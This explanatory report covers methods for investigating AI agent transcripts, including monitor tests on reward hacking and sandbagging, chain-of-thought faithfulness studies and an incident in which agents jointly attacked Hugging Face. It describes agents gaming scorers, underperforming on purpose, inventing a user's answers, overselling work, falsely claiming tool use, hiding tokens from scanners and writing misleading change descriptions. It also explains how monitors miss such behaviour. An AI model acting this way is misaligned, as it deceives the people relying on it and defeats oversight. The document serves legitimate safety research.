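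Some of the bad behaviour occurred naturally. METR looked for it in existing transcripts by checking unusual scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and using language models. People then reviewed every case. This produced 103 transcripts with reward hacking. In one, an agent that was supposed to make a training program run faster presented the untrained model as the result. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found only mild or ambiguous behaviour, such as agents that gave up with plenty of resources left.

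To get clearer examples, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways and not to get caught. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was "supposed to" sabotage the task, so METR had another model rewrite such phrases as the agent's own wishes. METR put all the other reasoning through the same process so that a monitor couldn't recognise the prompted runs by signs of editing. The dataset has 1,505 prompted transcripts.

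METR's staff and contractors also confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were benign. METR presumes that another 8,229 are benign, but estimates that 6% of those are mislabelled. That would be about 490 transcripts, more than the number of natural examples of bad behaviour in the dataset. METR sensibly tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

The monitors scored each transcript from 0 to 10. METR summarises their performance by the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect scoring would give 1. The best results were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

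METR estimated that it had time to check false alarms on about 5% of benign runs during an evaluation. At that false alarm rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. In a set with 103 cases of reward hacking and 1,014 benign runs, about 64% of the reward hacking monitor's flags would be correct. If only 1% of runs contained reward hacking, about 15% of its flags would be correct. The monitor could still be useful if METR had people to read the flagged runs, but METR couldn't assume a flag was correct without checking it.

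Hiding the chain of thought from monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, though METR had few suitable runs to test this. It made them clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. A sandbagging agent may do nothing visible except make a plausible mistake, while an agent that cheats usually has to write the cheat into its code, where a monitor can see it. METR also made the reasoning vaguer, shorter or partly in a foreign language, or added irrelevant musings, and the monitors did about as well as they did with the original reasoning.

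Some of the misses were surprisingly basic. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The agent described this in a code comment. The monitor, o4-mini, scored the run 0 on the grounds that the agent had not interfered with any timers. Having the monitor cite a passage would not have helped here, because it overlooked the relevant one.

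The monitors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5, the best of them, did so more than the others. This limits how far an analyst can tune a monitor. If nearly every transcript scores 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 4 to 6 changes almost nothing, and there are few doubtful cases in the middle to send to a person.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the monitors would do elsewhere. A natural case could enter the dataset only if METR had already found it. A cheat would be missing if it used none of the keywords, produced an ordinary score and went unnoticed by the language models, so the detection rates would not count it as a miss. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, monitors missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR found by other means. The sandbagging cases in the test came largely from a model that wrote openly about its plans. METR thinks that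 real sandbagging may be impossible to detect in a single transcript, and that evaluators may have to compare a model's performance across many tasks instead.

### Rare behaviour in real coding sessions

MALT can't show how common bad behaviour is, because METR chose the transcripts based on the behaviour in them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) tries to measure this in 8,600 real coding sessions, taken from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. It covers "overselling", which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening checks on the agent's work without permission.

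In one severe case that the judge, Claude Opus 5, had to recognise, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a product. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented an answer each time, recorded the results as the user's decisions, and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

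The researchers tried the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine every case the judge rated severe, make the best argument that the behaviour was absent, and decide whether to overturn the rating. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions. In the final results, 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling.

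A sceptical second reader is a good way to reduce false alarms, which the researchers particularly wanted to avoid. But the second model read only the cases the judge had flagged as severe, so it couldn't find any the judge had missed.

Measuring rates this low also requires very high specificity. If the whole process had 80% recall and 99% specificity, a flag rate of 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of 1.1%, and about half the flags would be wrong. With 99.9% specificity and the same recall, the true rate would be about 2.3%. Checking 100 random sessions can't distinguish these two specificities, since it would produce only about one false alarm at 99% and usually none at 99.9%. It also can't measure recall, because 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases. The figures are reasonable evidence that such behaviour happens in ordinary use at a rate of a few percent or less,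 but the decimal places don't mean much. The results also can't be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different and non-random set of sessions.

### What AI readers got wrong in the Hugging Face investigation

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR ran 12 searches, each for one type of behaviour, over all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol read each stretch of text, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to parts of the transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions. They produced well over a thousand pages, far more than the researchers could check.

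The researchers found several errors, some only after a long delay. An AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early draft of one figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked for anything interesting in the transcripts, many of the resulting claims did not hold up when checked. A classifier had so much trouble distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that METR combined the two categories.

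The most worrying error concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look innocent. The AI reader that summarised this did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The researchers asked a second AI reader to review the episode, and it said the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious. It argued that the agent had approval from the message board (that is, from other agents taking part in the attack) and that, for all the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved too.

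A second opinion from the same model made the account worse. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Two readers with the same tendency will agree more often than the evidence justifies, and an investigator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about agents working together against the rules could make it more inclined to mislead the researchers. METR saw no specific case of this. The charitable summaries don't prove that the model intended to protect other agents, because a model that simply adopts the perspective of whatever it reads would also produce them. In either case, the summaries would make the attack look less deceptive than it was.

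How much these errors matter depends on the finding. METR's count of about 700 attackers, or 54% of the 1,300 transcripts, came from one of the 12 searches. If that search had only 90% recall and 90% specificity, it would have missed about 70 attackers and raised about 60 false alarms, so the corrected count would be about 710. Errors would have to be much larger, or heavily one-sided, to overturn the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

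The same error rates would be too high for finding rare behaviour. If five of 1,300 agents had thought about warning a human, a search with 90% specificity would also wrongly flag about 130 others. METR searched for this behaviour and reports three to six examples, all of agents that briefly considered alerting someone and then did nothing. There were few enough for people to check each one by hand, but the count is still a range because it was hard to decide which cases qualified. We also don't know how many the search missed.

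METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes and written more useful reports. Changing the prompts also helped somewhat. The AI readers were unreliable, but without them most of the material would realistically have gone unread in the time available.

### Whether AI judges only move the problem

Evaluators turn to transcripts partly because they don't trust benchmark scores, which often come from automated graders. If another automated grader reads the transcripts, it may have the same problems. Somebody then has to evaluate that grader, then whatever evaluated it, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They add that having the best models read million-token transcripts repeatedly is expensive, and that the money might be better spent on more runs or tasks.

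They reply that log analysis can provide valuable information without being perfect. They think looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also argue that log analysis costs less than the alternatives. The judge has to read each transcript only a few times, while the agent had to process its growing history at every step, and an evaluator can learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

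The experience at OpenAI partly supports them. Many of the errors that METR describes occurred when AI readers had open-ended work, such as comparing datasets or summarising an episode, rather than a narrow question about a piece of text. But AI readers also failed on narrow questions. The monitor that overlooked the altered clock had the relevant code and a specific behaviour to look for, and so did METR's deception search, which missed the falsified tool calls.

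In practice, people can end the regress of models judging models by labelling a sample of transcripts themselves. If they carefully read 200 flagged and 500 unflagged runs, they can estimate how often the judge is wrong without a third model to check it. People will make mistakes too, but an analyst can measure how often they disagree. This method works only for behaviour that people can recognise. If the behaviour is a believable forgery or skilful sandbagging, the human labels may be wrong in the same places as the judge's, and a high score against them would be no evidence that the judge can detect it.

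## Inferring what the system knew and intended

Once people know what an agent did, they usually ask whether it knew that it shouldn't and what it was trying to achieve. A chain of thought seems to answer both questions. Suppose that in the invented run, the agent wrote "The user wants the tests left alone" shortly before it changed the date. That sentence directly supports only one of the three claims combined in "the agent knowingly cheated", though a reader could easily conclude all three from it.

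| Claim | In the invented run | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text mentions a fact | The agent wrote down the instruction about the tests | The passage itself, in the original text and not a summary |
| The fact influenced the action | The agent kept quiet about the edit because of the instruction | Otherwise identical runs with and without the instruction |
| The system pursued a goal | The agent was trying to get a pass by any available route | Several choices that serve the goal, especially after circumstances change |

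An agent can have information it never writes down. If an instruction appears in the agent's input, the investigator can say that the agent had it, whether or not the agent mentions it in its reasoning.

Claims about goals are the hardest to support, because the same behaviour often fits several goals. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's servers also ran the programs that agents had to exploit in their tasks. If so, the agents could have swapped in easier versions. It told other agents to look for a connection. After they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if it wanted to break in only to make the tasks easier. But its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

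### Testing whether the text reports what influenced an answer

Researchers often treat reasoning text as an explanation of what a model did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build chains of thought into their models or datasets also present them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

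*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025, Anthropic) used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention a hint that changes their answer. Some hints were social, such as a user suggesting an answer. Others looked like information the model shouldn't use, such as leaked grading code. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

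These rates need a correction for chance, because a model sometimes changes its answer for no visible reason. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 300 of 1,000 questions, but also switches to that option on 40 when researchers ask the same questions again without a hint. About 260 switches are due to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 65 cases, the correction raises the rate from 22% (65/300) to 25% (65/260). The researchers still don't know which 40 switches would have happened anyway, so they can measure the hint's influence across many runs but can't establish it in any single run.

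Chen and colleagues corrected for chance switches but assumed that they fall evenly across the options. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) points out that a model may rule out one or two options and guess among the rest. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of hard science questions twice without any hint, it got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Some answers attributed to unacknowledged hints may therefore have been lucky guesses, and the true mention rates may be somewhat higher.

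Leaving out a hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since no short narrative can include everything that affects a computation spread across a whole network. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget.

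This is a fair defence of the text as a partial account, but it doesn't help an investigator infer anything from what the text leaves out. If a hint that influenced the system goes unmentioned 75% of the time, and a hint that had no influence goes unmentioned nearly always, then the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the hint had no influence. An agent that never mentions the instruction to leave the tests alone may still have taken it into account.

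### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR suspected that this was why chains of thought so often left hints out, so it built a test with clues that took work to understand. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems too hard for the models to solve, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To find out which clues required reasoning, METR asked the models to decode each one without a chain of thought and recorded how often they succeeded.

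Across 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it. Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. In one of METR's illustrations, a model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then adds 7, which is the calculation in the clue. The model gives a false source for the numbers, but a reader can still see how it reached the answer. By the stricter standard, the text was unreliable even for difficult clues.

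METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on easy clues, because a model that jumps to the right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious. But if only 1% of runs used a clue, about four in five of the detector's flags would be wrong.

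The experiment was also quite artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to make the models use them. The runs with and without clues had different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues and couldn't defeat the detector. However, METR did not train any model to hide its reasoning.

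The result suggests that reasoning text is most useful to an investigator when the action is long and difficult. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has to work through many steps and will probably write down much of its plan. A model may need no written reasoning to favour some job applicants, flatter a user or behave a little differently when it recognises a test.

### Newer models

Anthropic's system cards have reported that hint tests no longer work well because recent Claude models rarely follow hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, disputes this. All thirty models it tested still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. They were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points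 when the replication left out questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without help.

The replication could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek R1. The model followed wrong hints much less often than they had reported, and seemed to acknowledge the hints it did follow much more often. Part of the difference in acknowledgement came from the choice of judge model. In the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgements than Claude 3 Opus, whose rate was close to the published one. A measured faithfulness rate therefore depends partly on how readily the judge model counts a statement as an acknowledgement.

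The newest GPT models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them. However, the developer releases only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out. Investigators who can read only summaries have the same problem.

OpenAI has the original text, and its own evaluations also point to a decline. They measure monitorability, which the GPT-6 Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tests this in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the model has an incentive to evade the monitor. The card reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra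 was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths, so the drop doesn't seem to come only from shorter answers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's earlier result. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. This is compatible with the conclusion about monitoring, because a model that misbehaves less often can still leave less evidence when it does.

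The decline may continue. OpenAI's Astra model uses looped Transformers, which can do more computation internally before writing anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

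### What agents report about their own actions

An agent's description of its actions, such as a final message, a progress report or a note attached to a code change, differs from its chain of thought. The agent writes the description for a reader, and an investigator can often compare it with the tool calls.

Sometimes a model claims to have used a tool when there are no tool calls to find. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the non-profit research laboratory Transluce reported tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no way to run code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. It told one user that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". In another conversation, it said it had used a program to check that a number was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

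The false claims don't show why the model made them. Transluce suggested that o3 may have made them partly because it had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, that reasoning was missing from its input, so it may have produced a plausible story instead. This could explain the later excuses, but not the original claim to have run a program.

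When an agent has tools, an investigator can list every action it claims to have taken and search the transcript for a matching call. "I ran the tests and they pass" is supported only if the transcript shows a command that ran the tests, a result in which they passed, and no later edit that could have broken the code. A missing call shows that a claim is false only if the transcript is complete, since a container reset or a background process could account for the gap. Agents can also falsify tool results, as dozens did in the Hugging Face incident, so the investigator also needs to check important claims against evidence outside the transcript.

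The record of an agent's tool calls can contradict the agent's own description of its work. One agent submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Another agent uploaded a malicious configuration file and called it a "standalone metadata test". METR could compare these descriptions with what the agents had written and done. The mismatch is strong evidence that the descriptions were misleading, even if the agents' reasoning never mentions a wish to mislead anyone.

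An agent's stated plans also need to be checked against what it did. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take down its own target program as an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Under pressure from another agent, it wrote that it would keep the promise. METR's AI reader didn't make clear whether it had confirmed that the agent took the program down, so the text supports only the claim that the agent said it would.

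### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour. The model could assign each agent more than one motive.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
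| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. Even if every label is correct, the count of 97 is not enough to tell whether the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, as METR believes, or the intruder wanted the solutions, as Hugging Face believes. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels, since 97 and 89 add up to 186.

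A separate classification of each agent's primary motive is more relevant to the disagreement. It labeled about 60% of agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' runs. METR warns that these motives were hard to tell apart, because an agent could look for records of other runs to learn how the scorer had treated them.

The scorer label may also apply to too many agents. Agents had been discussing on the message board how to fool the scorer for more than two days, so an AI reader could find talk of it in nearly any transcript. METR could test this by giving the same labels to agents that stayed out of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly, which leaves a few dozen for comparison. If nearly all of those also showed interest in the scorer, the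 label would reflect the board's general project rather than a reason for joining.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence for METR's view than the labels are. An agent that could already generate its answer but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it had little use for stolen answers and a strong reason to find out how the scorer worked.

The quotations suggest that many motives were vague. JAN183411, which first managed to run code on Hugging Face's servers, reasoned that logs from earlier agents might contain "novel exploration" even if all those agents had failed, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The quotations are good evidence that such reasons occurred, but they don't show how common each reason was, because METR and its AI readers selected quotations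 they found noteworthy.

The evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task is stronger. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR often found such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. This knowledge rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

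In a few cases, ethical reasoning does seem to have influenced an action. One agent called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it. Another found email credentials and asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner. Agent 38148c, which had found the way into Hugging Face's files, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked gave it up. The request, veto and response are much stronger evidence of influence than a passing mention of ethics, although the agent that asked was already hesitant and might not have sent the email anyway.

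### Why little talk of deceiving people proves little

METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks. For example, when a scanner rejected files that contained a stolen token, one agent decided to disguise the token. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak, but the searches can't establish that the agents seldom tried to deceive people.

Writing a bland description for a malicious file takes no planning, and METR's experiments with clues suggest that a model can do this kind of thing without any written reasoning. An AI reader may also miss or excuse such reasoning when it does appear. One agent's reasoning called for a "less suspicious" way to load some code. METR's AI reader interpreted this as less suspicious to an automated check on links, not to a person. That may be right, but the word could refer to either.

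The agents also had few chances to deceive people, because they mostly wrote to each other. If only 20 of 1,300 agents wrote something for a person to read, and 15 of those 20 gave a false description, deception would appear in about 1% of all transcripts but in three quarters of the transcripts where it was possible.

Some evidence suggests that agents rarely aimed to fool people. They wrote openly and at length about fooling the scorer, so a widespread and elaborate plan to fool people would probably have left traces in their reasoning too. OpenAI's researchers were also scanning the transcripts for severe deception and told METR that they had found nothing notable so far. This evidence makes a large hidden plan unlikely, but it is little help in judging how common small, opportunistic lies were. An investigator could measure those by collecting every code change, access request and message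 that agents wrote for people, and comparing each with what the agent was doing at the time.

### Whether a model can intend anything

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* attributes cheating on its tests to misalignment, on the grounds that the systems are aware that users don't want it "and cheat anyway". Some researchers object to describing models in these terms at all. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that both fields read human traits into striking anecdotes, and that AI researchers too often run studies without control conditions or a clear theory of what they are testing.

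The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a less demanding way to use such words. On his account, we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well. The claim that agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts is useful in this sense. It explains why agents with correct answers kept looking for other ways to pass, and it predicts that they would have submitted those answers if they had learned that the scorer would not read the transcripts. Nobody tested that prediction, but it is specific enough that a test could show it to be false.

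Dennett's approach seems sufficient for most incident investigations if the investigator tests the predictions and doesn't just collect quotations. It doesn't settle whether a model has experiences or deserves blame. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the message board, and METR describes such reactions as great excitement. The words are good evidence that the agent recognised what the board was for, but much weaker evidence that it felt anything.

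## Finding the cause by re-running and changing one thing

A transcript shows the order of events, but not what would have happened if one of them had been different. Suppose an agent in a hacking exercise calls a program that isn't installed, gets the message "command not found", tries something else and runs out of time. The agent might have failed even with the program installed, and other agents may have seen the same message and passed. The missing program may therefore not be the cause, though a reader will naturally blame it.

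A failed run can have several causes, and a weak model is only one of them.

| Possible cause | Typical sign in the log | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Faulty reasoning despite working tools and clear instructions | Use another model, or give a hint |
| Unclear or conflicting instructions | The agent obeys one instruction and breaks another | Reword the instructions |
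| Missing tools | "Command not found", connection timeouts | Install the tools |
| A broken task | Nearly every agent fails, including the best | Repair the task |
| A grading fault | The grader rejects an answer that looks right | Grade the same answer again |

Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with faults in the environment first, because they distort any measurement of the model. Instructions from different sources can also conflict. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. An agent that answered when it should have abstained may have been following the scaffold's prompt.

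### Comparing runs that passed with runs that failed

Kirgis and colleagues report that in many evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. To judge whether the errors caused the failures, an analyst also needs to know how common they were in runs that passed. The usual summary of this comparison is a risk ratio, which is the probability of success in runs with some feature divided by the probability in runs without it.

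In an invented set of 40 runs, 20 contain a "command not found" error. Seven of those passed (35%), compared with 13 of the other 20 (65%). The risk ratio is 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54, so runs with the error were about half as likely to pass. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.27 to 1.06, and just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

Even with thousands of runs, a ratio of 0.54 wouldn't show that the missing program mattered. The same 40 runs might divide like this:

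| | With the error | Without the error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exercises | 4 of 5 passed | 12 of 15 passed |
| Hard exercises | 3 of 15 passed | 1 of 5 passed |
| All exercises | 7 of 20 passed | 13 of 20 passed |

Agents passed 80% of the easy runs and 20% of the hard ones, with or without the error. Runs with the error passed less often overall because most of them were hard exercises, which need more unusual programs. So installing the program might not help at all.

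For larger samples, Kirgis and colleagues recommend regression models that adjust for the task, the model and the benchmark. But an analyst can adjust only for recorded differences. If agents tend to try obscure programs after they have already gone wrong, the error will be correlated with failure in every kind of exercise without causing any of it.

### How many runs a test needs

The direct test is to install the program, leave everything else alone and run the exercises again. One successful run proves little, because the same agent often passes and fails the same task on different attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

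METR runs each task six times. Six runs are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they are weak evidence about any single task, because an agent with a 40% chance of passing will fail all six about 5% of the time.

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. If installing a program raised the pass rate from 35% to 65%, an analyst would need about 40 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it raised the rate only to 45%, the analyst would need about 370 in each. These figures assume independent runs. Ten attempts at one exercise provide much less evidence about exercises in general than one attempt at each of ten exercises.

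It helps to run the same tasks in both conditions and compare the results task by task, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The analyst should also rerun the unchanged version instead of relying on old results, because a provider may have updated the model or a website the agent uses may have changed.

### Missing tools in InterCode

Transluce built Docent, a program that uses language models to search and summarise transcripts and can restart an agent from a saved point with altered input. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, tested it on InterCode, a benchmark in which agents search for hidden strings called flags. GPT-4o had tried each of 79 tasks five times and passed 68.6% of the attempts. When the researchers asked Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, they noticed how often the agent had called programs that weren't available.

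After a change to the agent's workspace, the benchmark pass rate rose to 78% on a re-run. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain. With 395 attempts in each round, a rough 95% interval for it runs from about 3 to 16 percentage points, and this is probably too wide because both rounds used the same tasks.

The researchers installed 14 packages and switched on network access, though a shorter summary from Transluce attributes the gain simply to adding the missing packages. One task required the agent to download a program, and the agent could solve it reliably once it was online. Some of the packages, such as `whois`, which looks up who owns an internet address, are of little use without a network. Network access could also help an agent find published solutions, which exist online for at least one of the tasks.

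The experiment is good evidence that the original workspace had been holding GPT-4o back, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the packages. To find out, the researchers could have run two more versions, one with only the packages and one with only the network.

After the changes, the agent still failed 11 tasks on all five attempts. Meng and colleagues checked these by hand and found that four were broken. In one, the agent had found the right flag, but the answer key contained a formatting mistake. In another, the correct answer had changed because an internet address had a new owner. The other two required the agent to look at images, which its scaffold didn't support.

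The researchers then tried to help the agent with the remaining seven, and it solved five. For one, they reminded it to look at a file named "hidden", which it had found and ignored. For another, they edited its code three times to fix a mistake it kept repeating.

These successes suggest that the agent was close to a solution, but with this method it is easy to credit a hint that did nothing. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task unaided will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time. If someone then tries ten useless hints, one per attempt, the agent will succeed at least once 65% of the time, and the hint used in that attempt will appear to have worked. A fair comparison would restart the agent from the same point the same number of times without a hint. The risk is smaller when a hint supplies exactly the step the agent had missed, as some of these did.

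### Changing a single passage

Restarting an agent partway through a run allows a more precise test, because everything up to that point stays the same. Meng and colleagues did this with the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, where error messages exposed the folder name `benchmark/harmful_tools/`. After receiving one of these messages, a Claude agent refused to plagiarise a short story. When the researchers shortened the folder name to `tools/` and resumed the run, the agent no longer refused.

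The edit removed two clues at once, so it doesn't show that Claude refused because it realised it was in a test. The word "benchmark" suggests a test, while "harmful" suggests that the request is wrong, and either could have prompted the refusal. Two further versions, each with only one of the words removed, could separate their effects. Each version would need several runs, since a model that refuses half the time will often respond differently even when the prompt stays the same.

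The researchers made a similar edit to a Cybench exercise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed it by reading the flag in a file accidentally left in its workspace. When they removed the flag from the tool's output, the model failed all ten attempts. This is strong evidence that it had relied on the leaked flag, but weaker evidence that it can't solve the exercise properly, because ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

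### Changing the evaluation software

Sometimes the factor to test is the harness. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) replaced part of its set of tasks and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. After both changes, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

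To see how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. METR suggests that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. When METR repeated the comparison on the new tasks with three models, o3's time horizons were nearly equal, at 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

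METR also compared the two systems on each of 170 tasks and found a significant difference on only three. Three such differences could easily arise by chance, and METR found nothing systematic when it looked more closely at the outliers. It concluded that the new software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. That seems right for the five models it tested on both systems, but GPT-5 was not one of them, so this experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's 55% rise came from the software.

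### Grading again without re-running

An investigator can often test a suspected grading fault without re-running the agent. If the harness stored the agent's answers, the investigator can correct the grader and grade them again. The agent's behaviour is the same in both versions, so any difference in the results must come from the grading. This works only if the agent didn't see the grader's verdict during the run, since a wrong verdict could have changed what it did next.

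Such faults can be large. Kirgis and colleagues report that METR found a scoring bug in HCAST, one of its software task collections, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In CORE-Bench, another benchmark, graders accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Someone looking for the cause of the agents' failures could have spent weeks reading transcripts in which the agents had done nothing wrong.

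Even if the grading is correct, the calculation that turns scores into a headline figure may contain a mistake. METR (2026) found an error in how it applied regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The mistake had therefore also distorted the trend, even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

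### Removing faulty tasks from τ-Bench

Kirgis and colleagues did not repair and re-run the 25 airline tasks in τ-Bench that they judged faulty. They removed them, which nearly doubled the average rate at which agents passed a task on all five attempts. Most of that rise follows from how rarely agents passed the removed tasks:

- All 50 tasks: 50 × 20.8% = 10.4 tasks passed on average
- The 25 tasks kept: 25 × 40.0% = 10.0 tasks passed
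- The 25 tasks removed: 10.4 − 10.0 = 0.4 tasks passed, or 1.6% of 25

Removing any 25 tasks with an average pass rate of 1.6% would have doubled the overall rate, even if those tasks had been sound and merely difficult. The researchers also started their search with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, so they were likely to remove tasks of this kind. Their other clue, that more capable agents failed a task relatively more often, is a better sign of a fault, because capable agents should do better on a task that is only hard.

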